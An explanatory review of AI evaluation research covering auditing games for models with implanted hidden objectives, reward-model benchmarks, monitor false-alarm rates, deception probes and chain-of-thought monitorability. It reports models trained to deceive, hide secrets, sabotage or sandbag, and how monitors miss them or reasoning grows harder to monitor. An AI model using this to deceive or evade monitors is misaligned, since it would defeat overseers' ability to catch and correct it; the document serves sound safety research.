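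Their own metric adds up these effects and uses R² to measure how well the total reproduces the model's predictions on new data. R² is 1 for a perfect match, 0 for doing no better than always predicting the average, and negative for doing worse. When they shuffled the values along each curve, so that a large floor area might now lower the price, the score for SHAP, a widely used attribution method, fell from 0.80 to −0.42. Infidelity did not reliably detect shuffled explanations. Their metric probably has an advantage in this test because it uses the curves directly, but an established measure of faithfulness should still detect a nonsensical explanation.

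Complexity and sparseness did worse, giving damaged explanations better scores than intact ones. Both depend only on how unevenly an explanation distributes importance among the features. Calculating them doesn't require running the model, so they cannot show that an explanation is wrong, though they may still indicate how easy it is to read.

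## Do interpretability tools that score well help the people and agents who use them?

Interpretability tools that score well do not reliably help the people and agents who use them. Some tools that produce useful evidence in a standalone test have made no difference to the AI agent that used them, and one made the agent much worse at its job. Most of the clear successes involve models in which researchers had implanted a flaw, and how much a tool helped depended heavily on how they had implanted it.

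### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, sorted evaluations of interpretability by who takes part and what they do:

| Level | Who takes part | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functionally grounded | Nobody | Measuring how few features a model uses |
| Human-grounded | Usually lay people, on a simplified task | Predicting a model's output from an input and an explanation |
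| Application-grounded | The intended users, on the real task or part of it | Doctors diagnosing patients with the tool's help |

Nearly all the scores for sparse autoencoders belong to the first level, tests without people. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought such tests were most appropriate once experiments with people had validated the measure or the type of model. For tests on real tasks, they recommended a demanding baseline based on how much a human-written explanation helps someone else do the same task.

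They left open which proxies suit which applications, and suggested finding out with a large table that has a row for each real task, a column for each method, and the method's performance on the task in each cell. Patterns in the table could show which tasks need similar explanations. Filling it would be expensive because every cell requires an experiment in a real application.

### Predicting an AI's answer and making a decision

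*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compared a simplified task with a real one. Participants saw photographs of 24 plates of food, and the question was whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients. A simulated AI also answered, and got 6 of the 24 wrong. It explained its answers with either four photographs of similar plates or a list of the main ingredients it had recognised.

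In the simplified task, 183 people knew the true fat content and had to predict the AI's answer, a common test of whether an explanation helps people understand a system. In the real task, 65 people saw the AI's answer with its explanation and then gave their own. Everyone saw each kind of explanation for half of the plates.

| Task | Measure | Similar plates | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|---|
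| Predicting the AI's answer | Trust (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| | Share who preferred it, % | 62 | 38 |
| | Accuracy, % | 64 | 64 |
| Making a decision | Trust (1 to 5) | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| | Share who preferred it, % | 37 | 63 |
| | Accuracy when the AI was right, % | 78 | 81 |
| | Accuracy when the AI was wrong, % | 63 | 48 |

People predicted the AI's decisions equally well with either explanation, but when they made their own decisions, they caught its mistakes more often with the photographs. Preferences also reversed between the two tasks. Users of the real system preferred and trusted the explanations that made them worse at catching mistakes, so a developer who skipped the simplified prediction task and only asked these users what they liked would still have chosen badly.

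Buçinca and colleagues think the difference comes from mental effort. Predicting the AI's answer requires studying the explanation, but someone making a decision can skip the explanation and accept the answer. People rated the lists of ingredients as more demanding, so they may have relied on the AI to avoid working through them. A follow-up with 11 people fits this account. They did the real task while thinking aloud, which forced them to pay attention, and 8 preferred the photographs, as most people had in the simplified task.

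On the study's real task, people were right 46% of the time without any AI and 68% of the time when they saw only the AI's answers. Adding explanations raised this to 74%, but people would have scored 75% by copying every answer from the AI.

The differences in trust are small, and the groups in the two baselines had fewer than 20 people each, but Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results. The study is good evidence that a simplified task can mislead, though one task about food can't show how often this happens.

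### Auditing games

In safety research, the real task is often to find out whether a model has a dangerous tendency that its developers don't know about. Researchers can't easily score attempts at this on an ordinary model, because nobody knows the right answer. So in an auditing game, one team trains a behaviour into a model, and others try to discover it.

Sam Marks and colleagues ran such a game with human researchers in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Their model had a hidden objective of exploiting errors in the system that scored its answers. Three of four teams found it, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) recount in *AuditBench*. The result shows that skilled people with good tools can succeed, but four attempts are too few to compare one tool with another. A team that knows the answer can't play again, and auditors are few and differ in skill.

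Later in 2025, Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic gave the same game to an AI agent, a language model that uses tools over many steps. Unlike a person, an agent can start afresh as often as an experiment requires. A single agent won 13% of the time under realistic conditions and tended to fixate on its early ideas. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the win rate to 42%. Interpretability tools and a search tool for the training data were key to winning.

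That is favourable evidence for interpretability, but it concerns one model, and the researchers had used the same game while developing the agent. The agent sometimes struggled in ways that a person wouldn't, such as losing track of a long investigation. A tool might therefore help a human auditor but not an agent, or the other way round.

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) tested tools without an investigation. They trained models to use a secret, such as the user's gender, but deny knowing it. A smaller language model then had to guess the secret from one exchange and a tool's output. Some tools were black-box, using only the trained model's inputs and outputs, while others were white-box, reading or changing its internal activations.

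White-box tools usually helped the guesser, but the best black-box tools helped more, with success rates above 90% on two of the three kinds of secret. As a control, Cywiński and colleagues took the same white-box readings from the original model, which had no secret. These readings mostly gave no benefit or made the guesses worse, so the white-box tools helped by providing information about the secret, not just more text to read.

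In this set-up, the guesser always receives the tool's output. It never has to decide whether to use the tool, what to ask or which lead to follow, and those decisions mattered a great deal in AuditBench.

### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 test models from Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. They implanted 14 behaviours, including flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and cheating on programming tasks by writing code designed only to pass the tests. Each behaviour appears in four models. Two learned it from example conversations and two from documents that describe it. Within each pair, one model had stronger training against confessing.

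The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. It could always chat with the test model, and in 12 of the 13 configurations it had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to name ten possible hidden behaviours, and another language model judged whether any of them was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the agent 16 times for every combination of test model and tool, or 896 times per tool.

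Three of the black-box tools change how the agent samples text from the model. Text completion has the model continue plain text outside a chat, user sampling has it write the user's next message, and prefilling lets the agent write the first words of the model's answer. In the automated versions, a second language model writes 20 or 100 varied prompts and returns all the results at once.

| Addition to ordinary chat | Success, % |
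|---|---|
| Automated text completion | 58.0 |
| Automated user sampling | 53.2 |
| Automated prefilling | 51.6 |
| None | 35.5 |
| The same three tools without automation | 34.5 to 35.0 |
| Results from Petri | 30.9 |
| Honesty steering | 22.3 |

Petri is a separate auditing agent that holds many test conversations with a model. Honesty steering, one of five white-box tools, alters the model's activations to make its answers more honest. The two best white-box tools were activation oracles (models trained to describe activations in words) and another form of steering, based on answers that lead to confessions. Each beat ordinary chat on 8 of the 14 behaviours, but both did much worse than the automated black-box tools.

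Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall, but they made a large difference in one case. The agent had to find a model's bias against AI regulation, which appeared only when someone discussed specific legislation. It succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with the autoencoder. The autoencoder showed active latents for AI governance and criticism of government, and the agent followed these up with questions about policy. On the same model, the agent did better with other tools, succeeding in 14 runs with activation oracles and 15 with automated prefilling.

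The score does not measure false alarms, because the agent gets ten guesses with no penalty for wrong ones, and every model has something to find. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) did include benign models, testing two alongside three that the researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic. A person working with an automated agent identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither benign model. Random guessing would get all five right only one time in 32. The saboteurs were fairly easy to catch, though, because the researchers had not trained them to hide what they were doing.

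### Why useful evidence did not help

Sheshadri and colleagues call the difference between a tool's standalone results and its benefit to the agent the "tool-to-agent gap".

Part of the gap exists because the agent underused its tools or used them badly. In two thirds of the runs that offered text completion, the agent never called it. The agent with the ordinary version succeeded only about 15% of the time on behaviours that the automated version reliably revealed in document-trained models. With prefilling, it often wrote an opening that the model would probably have produced anyway. Automation helped because the agent no longer had to make these choices.

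Other tools distracted the agent from things it would have found by itself. Petri's standard scenarios mostly concern dramatic opportunities for sabotage, which have little to do with most of the implanted behaviours. Agents that read its summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents with chat alone, and half of them used those questions to pursue ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation. They were better at finding a model that deferred to users who were wrong (41 of 64 runs, compared with 17), but worse at finding one that withheld information to protect animals (37 of 64, compared with 60). Honesty steering made models report faults they didn't have, which the agent then investigated.

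Agents didn't always reach the right hypothesis, even when they had relevant evidence. For the model that cheated on programming tests, the autoencoder showed latents for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding but never tested for cheating. For a model that grew more enthusiastic during a conversation, Petri's summaries described the behaviour directly, but agents mistook it for sycophancy.

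An invented example shows how these problems combine. Suppose an agent uses a tool in a third of its runs, the tool reveals good evidence in 90% of those, and the agent draws the right conclusion from half of that evidence. The tool then leads to success in only 1/3 × 0.9 × 0.5, or 15%, of runs. A standalone test would measure only the 90%, and would miss any harm from the tool distracting the agent.

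Some of this may be specific to weak agents. Sheshadri and colleagues expect the gap between a tool and its automated version to narrow as agents become more capable. A better agent should call its tools more often and choose better prompts, but it would still have to recognise which of many clues matters.

### The quick tests behind the tools

Running the agent is expensive, so Sheshadri and colleagues tuned their tools on quicker tests that apply each tool in a fixed way, without an agent. In one test, a language model reads all of a tool's outputs at once and makes ten guesses at the hidden behaviour. In the other, a judge that already knows the behaviour decides whether each output reveals it or comes close enough for an investigator to find it. The score on this second test is the share of models for which at least 10% of the outputs pass.

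The second test deliberately leaves out the difficulty of forming a hypothesis. A judge that knows the model cheats on programming tests sees a latent for competitive programming formats as a strong clue, but an agent that doesn't know this sees it as one item in a long list.

Honesty steering is the clearest example of a tool that the quick test misjudged. Sheshadri and colleagues chose the steering strength by measuring how often the steered answers gave evidence of the real behaviour, while keeping the answers coherent. At that strength, steering lowered the agent's success rate by 13 percentage points. This is probably because the agent has to check a false confession, while a judge that has been told the real behaviour can ignore it.

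The choice of models for tuning may also have made some tools look better than they are. Sheshadri and colleagues tuned on 12 models, which covered six behaviours and all had the weaker training against confession. One was the model biased against AI regulation, on which the autoencoder did so well. The tuning only set general thresholds, such as how closely related a group of latents had to be, so it probably doesn't explain the whole jump from 1 success to 8. A similar jump on a model outside the tuning set would be stronger evidence.

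### How training the test models changed the results

The ranking of tools depended on how the test models had learned their behaviour. Automated text completion succeeded in 86.6% of runs on document-trained models with the weaker training against confession, and in 82.6% on those with the stronger training. Its overall average was 58.0%, so its average on conversation-trained models must have been about 31%. On conversation-trained models with the stronger training, 9 of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 points.

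White-box tools showed a similar pattern. Compared with chat alone, they raised success by an average of 6.7 points on document-trained models with the weaker training, but changed it by less than a point on conversation-trained models with the same training. With the stronger training, they lowered success by 3.5 points on document-trained models and 3.8 on conversation-trained ones. Someone who tested only the first group, which was the easiest, would have concluded that white-box tools help auditors.

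*AuditBench*'s overall ranking therefore partly reflects its mix of models. Half of them learned from documents, and having a model continue plain text is a good way to reveal what it learned from them. User sampling benefited in a similar way. One model praised only researchers from Anthropic, and when the tool had it write a user's message, it wrote as users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent found this behaviour in 14 of 16 runs on a conversation-trained model and 15 of 16 on a document-trained one, although none of the white-box tools helped. Both tools may be detecting traces of the implanting process that a naturally occurring flaw would not leave.

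Cywiński and colleagues had met this problem too. In an early draft, they trained some of their models almost entirely on material related to the secret. This biased the models' activations so strongly towards the secret that white-box tools looked unrealistically effective at finding a secret word. They then mixed in ten times as much unrelated chat data. A later method, from *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, looks for the main direction of change in a model's weights. It also did much better than earlier methods on *AuditBench*'s document-trained models but stayed near the baseline on conversation-trained ones.

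A model's confession rate is a poor predictor of how hard the model is to audit. In the team's March 2026 figures, the models with the stronger training confessed on about 2% of test prompts if they had learned from documents and about 1% if they had learned from conversations. Despite these similar rates, automated text completion found most of the behaviours in the models that learned from documents but few in those that learned from conversations.

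A test model also has to show its implanted behaviour, or there is nothing to find. Sheshadri and colleagues report that all their Llama models showed theirs more than the original model did. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) applied a stricter check to 13 *AuditBench* models, with criteria fixed in advance. A model had to show its behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than an unaltered Qwen3-14B. Only 7 of the 13 passed. The comparison with Qwen3-14B suggests that these were the smaller test models, which Sheshadri and colleagues built on Qwen. If so, the result doesn't directly undermine the main figures.

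Implanting can also have side effects. Sheshadri and colleagues found that some of their models kept writing after finishing an answer and invented a reply from the user. They traced this to the training data for the models with stronger training against confession, where about 11% of the examples mistakenly ended with a user's message. They corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated all the experiments. In the worst-affected model, the share of responses with an invented reply fell from 66.3% to 0.6%.

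In an online discussion of *AuditBench*, readers disagreed about what its results imply for interpretability. One was surprised that training models to resist black-box questioning had weakened white-box tools about as much, and saw this as significant evidence against using interpretability for audits. Another replied that it was mainly evidence against the current tools, since researchers have explored only a small part of what is possible. The second reading seems better supported, because the benchmark tested five white-box tools with one weak agent, on models whose flaws may differ from those of real systems.

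### Behaviours that nobody implanted

In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested interpretability tools on behaviours that nobody had deliberately implanted. Their system reads a model's ordinary responses, picks out odd behaviour, and edits the prompt to find the cause. For example, a model made a coding error that seemed to come from misleading parameter names. If so, renaming the parameters should prevent the error, and the researchers can check by running the model again.

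A second agent saw the original exchange and a proposed edit, and estimated the probability that the edit would change the behaviour. Some agents could also use a sparse autoencoder, an activation oracle or a natural-language autoencoder, which describes activations in words. Karvonen and colleagues chose these tools because each had helped in earlier auditing games. Agents with any of these tools predicted no better than an agent that only read the exchange. This held for two target models and three families of predicting agent, and manual and automated attempts to make the tools more useful did not change the result.

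The agents did consider the tools' outputs, and sometimes benefited. For the coding error, one tool's output included the statement that the model was probably generating a number between "min" and "max", which pointed to the misleading names. But other outputs missed the relevant information or misled the agent. Most described the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, both already visible in the exchange, without connecting them. In the full version of *Would this change your answer?* (2026), a language model judged the natural-language autoencoder's outputs for edits that changed the behaviour. It found an explicit statement of cause for only 0.6% of them.

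Implanted behaviours may not explain the whole difference, because the task changed along with the models. Investigators in an auditing game have to identify the behaviour, whereas in this test they are told the behaviour and have to find its cause. Most of the behaviours were also simple, such as coding mistakes. Karvonen and colleagues point out that a more sophisticated behaviour, such as deceiving a grader, might have a clearer internal representation.

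Anthropic uses similar tools in the safety reports for its own models, often to support claims about what a model believed. Karvonen and colleagues still consider such readings valuable, but advise treating any causal claim based on them as suggestive until an experiment confirms it. They also suggest that the reports separate what a tool revealed from what a reader could already see in the transcript. Most case studies don't make this comparison, so readers generally can't tell how much the tool added.

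## Do test scores of reward models and monitors predict good oversight?

A reward model's test scores predict its results well when it only chooses among finished answers, but much less well when another model trains on the rewards it gives. Nearly all of a monitor's alarms can be false even when its test score is excellent, because the behaviour it looks for is usually rare.

### How developers test reward models

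A reward model scores a language model's answers, and developers use the scores to train the language model to give answers people prefer. The usual test consists of pairs of answers to the same prompt, one better than the other. A reward model's accuracy is the share of pairs in which it scores the better answer higher. The benchmark *RewardBench* (2024) uses pairs in which one answer is better for a subtle but checkable reason, such as a bug or a wrong fact in the other answer.

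The extrinsic test of a reward model is to use it and then judge the language model's answers. The simplest use is best-of-N sampling, in which the language model writes N answers and the reward model picks one, with no further training. Reinforcement learning instead uses an algorithm such as PPO (proximal policy optimisation) to repeatedly adjust the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

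*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes testing a reward model by using it to train another model as expensive and noisy, since the result also depends on the algorithm, the amount of compute and many other settings. Another difficulty, similar to Belz's objection to human ratings, is that human approval is used both to train the reward model and to judge the outcome. An error that people tend to make can therefore go unnoticed at both stages.

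### Early comparisons

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, tested nine reward models by using each one to train a chat model. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small chat model from Meta, wrote 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. For each prompt, they paired the answer that a reward model scored highest with one it scored lower. They then trained a separate copy of Llama on each reward model's pairs, using DPO (direct preference optimisation), which makes the preferred answer in each pair more likely. They put the nine copies on Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between answers from two anonymous models, and collected 12,190 votes.

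The best predictor of the votes was a reward model's accuracy on earlier choices by the site's users, with a correlation of about 0.77. The correlation reached 0.80 when Frick and colleagues scored each reward model by its accuracy on close to its worst type of prompt instead of its average accuracy, perhaps because training exploits any weak spot. Scores on RewardBench correlated negatively with the votes, but the team had picked reward models that did well on RewardBench, so the differences between the models' scores were probably small. Despite those high scores, four of the nine left the chat model with a slightly lower rating than it had before training, though within the margin of error.

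With nine reward models, a correlation of 0.77 is compatible with a true value from about 0.2 to 0.95. It is also probably somewhat too high, because it is the best result among many measures.

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, simulated human votes to avoid the cost of collecting them. They trained ten reward models on the same preference data, flipping a different share of the labels for each. They then treated each model in turn as the true judge of quality and the other nine as imperfect substitutes. For each substitute, they measured the share of the possible improvement that training on it achieved. If training on the true judge raises the average true score from 2 to 6, and training on a substitute raises it only to 5, the share is 0.75.

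The rank correlation between accuracy and this outcome was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for PPO, but reward models with similar accuracy could still give quite different results. The most informative test pairs compared a middling answer with a poor one for best-of-N, and a very good answer with a middling one for PPO. This is probably because PPO pushes the language model further towards the top of the scale, where a reward model's mistakes matter more.

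### Choosing answers and training on them

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built *RewardBench 2*, a harder version of RewardBench. Most questions have one right answer and three wrong ones, so guessing scores 25% instead of 50%, and most of the prompts are unpublished questions from real users. They had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 answers to problems from seven benchmarks, including tests of mathematics, coding and factual knowledge. The correlation between a reward model's score on RewardBench 2 and the quality of its picks was 0.87.

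They also used 17 reward models to train a language model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, with PPO. Before this training, the language model averaged 54.1 over nine benchmarks. The weakest reward models gave worse results than the others, but most of those scoring between 49.8 and 68.5 on RewardBench 2 raised the average to about 60. As with word vectors on noun phrases, the results in that range differed too little for the score to predict much.

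The exceptions were reward models that did not match the training set-up, and some of these were among the top scorers. A reward model built from Llama 3.1 Instruct often failed to improve the Tulu model, although both descend from the same base model. Results also dropped when a reward model had been trained on a different mix of prompts from the one used in PPO. Other benchmarks also predicted best-of-N results well and PPO results badly. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply a top reward model's recipe to their own language model instead of downloading the reward model itself.

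### Why an accurate reward model can teach slowly

Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, while reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart they are. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, show that this can make a perfectly accurate reward model worse than an inaccurate one. Here is an invented example in which a language model gives each of three answers a third of the time:

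| Answer | True quality | Score from reward model A | Score from reward model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 0 | 0.49 | 0.1 |
| Fair | 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.9 |
| Good | 1 | 0.51 | 0.8 |

Model A ranks all three pairs correctly. Model B gets one wrong, scoring the fair answer above the good one. The simplest form of reinforcement learning pushes each answer up or down by its probability times the difference between its score and the current average score. Model A's average is 0.50 and no answer's score differs from it by more than 0.01, so each training step changes very little. Model B's average is 0.60, and the poor answer scores 0.5 below it. True quality at first rises 44 times as fast with B as with A. With enough training, though, the language model would end up giving the fair answer with B and the good one with A.

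Razin and colleagues call the relevant quantity reward variance, the average squared distance between a score and the average score across the answers the language model tends to write. It is about 0.00007 for A and 0.127 for B. They prove a lower limit on the training time needed for a given improvement. This limit is proportional to variance^(−1/3), so it is ten times longer when the variance is 1,000 times smaller.

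Multiplying all of A's scores by 40 would fix the example, but rescaling won't work in every case, because a reward model can spread its scores widely over answers in general and still give nearly equal scores to the ones a particular language model writes.

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained five reward models on different mixtures of answers from their language model, Pythia-2.8B, and answers from an existing dataset. They added a sixth that ranked every pair correctly but had its scores squeezed together. The table shows four of the six:

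| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on Pythia's answers | Accuracy on the dataset's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on Pythia's answers | 0.630 | 0.660 | 0.630 |
| Trained on half of each | 0.555 | 0.640 | 0.758 |
| Trained on the dataset's answers | 0.314 | 0.587 | 0.762 |
| Perfect ranking, squeezed scores | 0.111 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

After one pass through the training prompts, the increase in true quality correlated with reward variance at 0.83 and with accuracy on Pythia's own answers at −0.28. An average of variance and accuracy had the strongest correlation, at 0.94. The negative correlation is partly due to the artificial sixth model, and Razin and colleagues say the relationship depends on which reward models are compared. Accuracy also matters more in longer training, when a language model may learn to exploit a reward model's errors.

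In another experiment, they trained several language models with four public reward models, whose RewardBench scores ranged from 65.4 to 90.9. The best reward model differed from one language model to another, so no single ranking of the reward models could have been right for all of them. The scores given by the reward model with the lowest RewardBench score had the highest variance, and training with it raised those scores the most, but it was too inaccurate to produce the best answers.

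### Which errors matter

Some of a reward model's errors are harmless, and a few help. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) simulates a language model that often gives a mediocre answer worth 0.8, rarely gives an excellent one worth 1, and otherwise gives answers worth −1. With correct scores, training first concentrates on the mediocre answer and gets stuck there for a long time. If the reward model wrongly scores the mediocre answer as −1, training goes straight to the excellent one.

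Shang and colleagues used this analysis to adjust the accuracy score. Their version does not count a wrong ranking as an error if all the worse answers still score below the language model's current average, because training will generally not push the model towards those answers. They compared it with ordinary accuracy on 13 reward models and four language models. The adjusted score usually predicted the gain in true quality better, but no version had a correlation above 0.4, and some correlations were negative.

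The main results vary with how the reward model is used. Some of the correlations below are Pearson and others are rank correlations, so small differences between rows mean little:

| Study | Reward models | Use | Correlation between accuracy and result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malik and colleagues | 113 | Best-of-N | 0.87 |
| Wen and colleagues | 10 | Best-of-N | 0.75 |
| Frick and colleagues | 9 | DPO | 0.77 |
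| Wen and colleagues | 10 | PPO | 0.61 |
| Razin and colleagues | 6 | Reinforcement learning | −0.28 |
| Shang and colleagues | 13 | Reinforcement learning | Below 0.4 |

Best-of-N gives the more consistent results because it uses only the order of the scores, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice. The evidence on reinforcement learning is limited because Wen, Razin, Shang and their colleagues all used another reward model's scores as the true measure of quality, which made the experiments affordable. Only Frick and colleagues measured whether people preferred the result.

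Recent benchmarks try to predict results better by testing something closer to the intended use. *R-Align* (2026) studies reward models that write out their reasons before giving a verdict. Verdict accuracy alone only weakly predicted results after training, while a score that also checked the reasons had a correlation of 0.947 with those results on one benchmark. Checking the reasons helps because a reward model that is right for the wrong reasons can misdirect training later. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models can follow individual users' preferences, reports that its scores correlate more strongly with best-of-N and PPO results than those of other benchmarks.

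A specialised benchmark does not always add much to a general one. In *PRMB* (2026), a benchmark for counselling conversations had a rank correlation of 0.700 with best-of-N results, compared with 0.633 for the general RewardBench 2. The reported p-values imply that only about nine reward models were tested, too few to distinguish these figures. The best-of-N results were also measured by similarity to a reference counsellor's reply, which is a proxy for good counselling. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) points out that reward models and automatic metrics do much the same job, and connects the problem to research on evaluating metrics, such as the work on translation scores.

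### Why a good monitor can raise mostly false alarms

A monitor gives each action or answer a score and flags those that score above a threshold. Its true positive rate is the share of bad cases it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of harmless cases it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both rates.

AUROC, called AUC in the earlier comparisons of probes, is the chance that a random bad case scores above a random good one. It summarises performance over all thresholds. If two bad cases score 0.9 and 0.4, and three good cases score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2, the bad case scores higher in five of the six pairs of one bad and one good case, so AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83.

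These measures do not depend on how common bad cases are, but the usefulness of an alarm does. Suppose that 1 action in 10,000 is bad, and that a monitor catches 90% of bad actions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. In a million actions, it produces:

| | Actions | Flags |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 100 | 90 |
| Harmless | 999,900 | 9,999 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,089 |

Only 90 of the 10,089 flags are right, or fewer than 1 in 100. For half of the flags to be right, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.009%. Yet if the scores of bad and harmless actions follow bell curves of equal width, this monitor has an AUROC of about 0.995, which looks almost perfect.

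Two monitors with the same AUROC can also perform very differently at the strict thresholds that rare events require. For example, two monitors could both have an AUROC of 0.75, where the first scores half of the bad cases above every good case but can't distinguish the other half from good cases, and the second scores half of the good cases below every bad case but can't distinguish the rest from bad cases. At a false positive rate of 1%, the first catches about 50% of bad cases and the second catches 2%. A developer choosing a monitor for rare behaviour therefore needs the true positive rate at a very low false positive rate, measured on a large number of good cases.

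### Deception probes on new data

A deception probe has to work on lies unlike those it was trained on, because developers can't collect examples of every way a model might deceive. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) trained probes for Llama 3.3 70B on simple material, such as responses written under instructions to be honest or deceptive. They then tested the probes on more realistic deception, including a model that concealed insider trading and one that deliberately did badly on safety tests. AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999. With the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary chat, the probes caught 95 to 99% of the deceptive responses.

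This is a good result on changed data, especially compared with the "living room" latent, which did not respond to the same phrase in French. But a 1% false positive rate, as in the example above, would give about 10,000 false alarms per million harmless responses. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues considered the performance insufficient for a robust defence.

Wider tests were less favourable. In *Liars' Bench* (2025), Kretschmar and colleagues varied both a model's reason for lying and what the lie was about. Existing detection methods consistently missed some kinds of lie, particularly when a reader could not tell from the transcript alone whether the model had lied. A probe would be most valuable in those cases, because a monitor that reads only the text can't catch them.

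A probe can also fail in use while its AUROC stays the same. Suppose it gives both honest and deceptive responses higher scores on programming tasks than on chat, but their ranking does not change. A threshold that flagged 1% of honest chat responses may then flag far more of the honest programming responses. Tests on new data should therefore keep the old threshold and report the false positive and false negative rates as well as AUROC.

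### Scoring how readable a model's reasoning is

Many models write working notes, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. Another language model can read these notes and look for problems. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, this can be far more effective than looking only at actions and outputs. It works only if the notes contain the information the monitor needs, a property OpenAI calls monitorability. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) quotes OpenAI's definition of monitorability, which is a monitor's ability to "accurately predict a specified property of an agent's actions".

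OpenAI's December 2025 study, *Monitoring Monitorability*, introduced three kinds of test. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026), which reuses six of the individual tests, gives examples:

| Kind of test | What the monitor has to work out | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention | Whether something in the prompt influenced the answer | A science question that comes with a hint |
| Process | Which steps the model took | The theorems it used to solve a mathematics problem |
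| Outcome property | Whether the output has a certain property | Claiming to have finished a task when necessary information was missing |

In these examples, the monitor sees the reasoning and some background on the task, but not the final answer.

The score, called g-mean², is the share of bad cases that the monitor catches (the true positive rate) times the share of harmless cases that it leaves alone (the true negative rate). A monitor that catches 80% of bad cases and clears 90% of harmless ones scores 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72. A monitor that flags everything scores 0, and one that flags half of all cases at random scores 0.25. The monitor in the base-rate example would score 0.9 × 0.99, or 0.891, even though over 99% of its flags are wrong. The score is therefore suitable for comparing how much different models' reasoning reveals, but a developer can't use it to work out how many false alarms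 to expect.

The score also depends on the monitor. OpenAI used GPT-5 Thinking with high reasoning effort, and a weaker monitor might miss clues in the same notes. g-mean² scores are comparable only if the monitor and test cases are the same.

Intervention tests have an additional source of noise, because a model may change its answer by chance rather than because of the hint. The monitor then has no influence to find. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) released most of OpenAI's test datasets, the code for the score, and a filter that makes the results less sensitive to cases where noise dominates.

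### Two proxies for monitorability

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) uses two simpler measures, which it describes as imperfect proxies. The first is how well a model solves problems without writing any reasoning. If a model can do a task this way, its written reasoning may contain nothing useful to a monitor. The second is controllability, the model's ability to follow instructions about what its written reasoning contains. A model with little control over its reasoning is less likely to be able to keep something out of it.

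OpenAI found that models with lower perplexity after pretraining, and models with some changes in architecture, were better at solving problems without notes. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase controllability. OpenAI concluded that reasoning will become harder to monitor as models become more intelligent.

The finding on reinforcement learning complicates a more reassuring result from March 2026, when OpenAI reported that models had surprisingly little control over their reasoning and that this control fell quickly with more post-training. The two results need not conflict, since post-training includes more than reinforcement learning and its effect may depend on the type of training. But they show that a trend in controllability from one set of models may not hold for the next.

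The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, measured similar abilities in unreleased models. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. The accompanying technical report, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute expected.

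The largest reported change was in solving problems without notes. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems estimated to take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the best earlier model that AISI tested could solve problems estimated to take about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning, but still struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested this only with explicit instructions, so the result does not indicate how often models leave things out in ordinary use.

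The evidence on whether these proxies track monitorability is mixed. *The First Few Tokens Matter* compared controllability with scores on six of OpenAI's monitorability tests across 12 models. The rank correlations depended on both the instruction the model had to follow and the monitorability test, so a single controllability score is not a dependable substitute for testing a monitor.

For GPT-6 Astra, the results of the direct test and the proxy agree. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's system card, which reports that the model scored lower than earlier models on the standard monitorability tests. One model can't establish a correlation, but the agreement makes it more likely that AISI's result on unwritten reasoning is relevant to monitoring.

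No single proxy covers every way that monitoring can fail. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* identifies one gap in its title. A model may need its chain of thought to solve a problem without that reasoning revealing what the monitor is looking for. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) proposes five conditions in sequence, each with its own indicator, ending with whether the monitor catches harm. When several indicators give a warning at once, the earliest broken condition shows where monitoring first failed.

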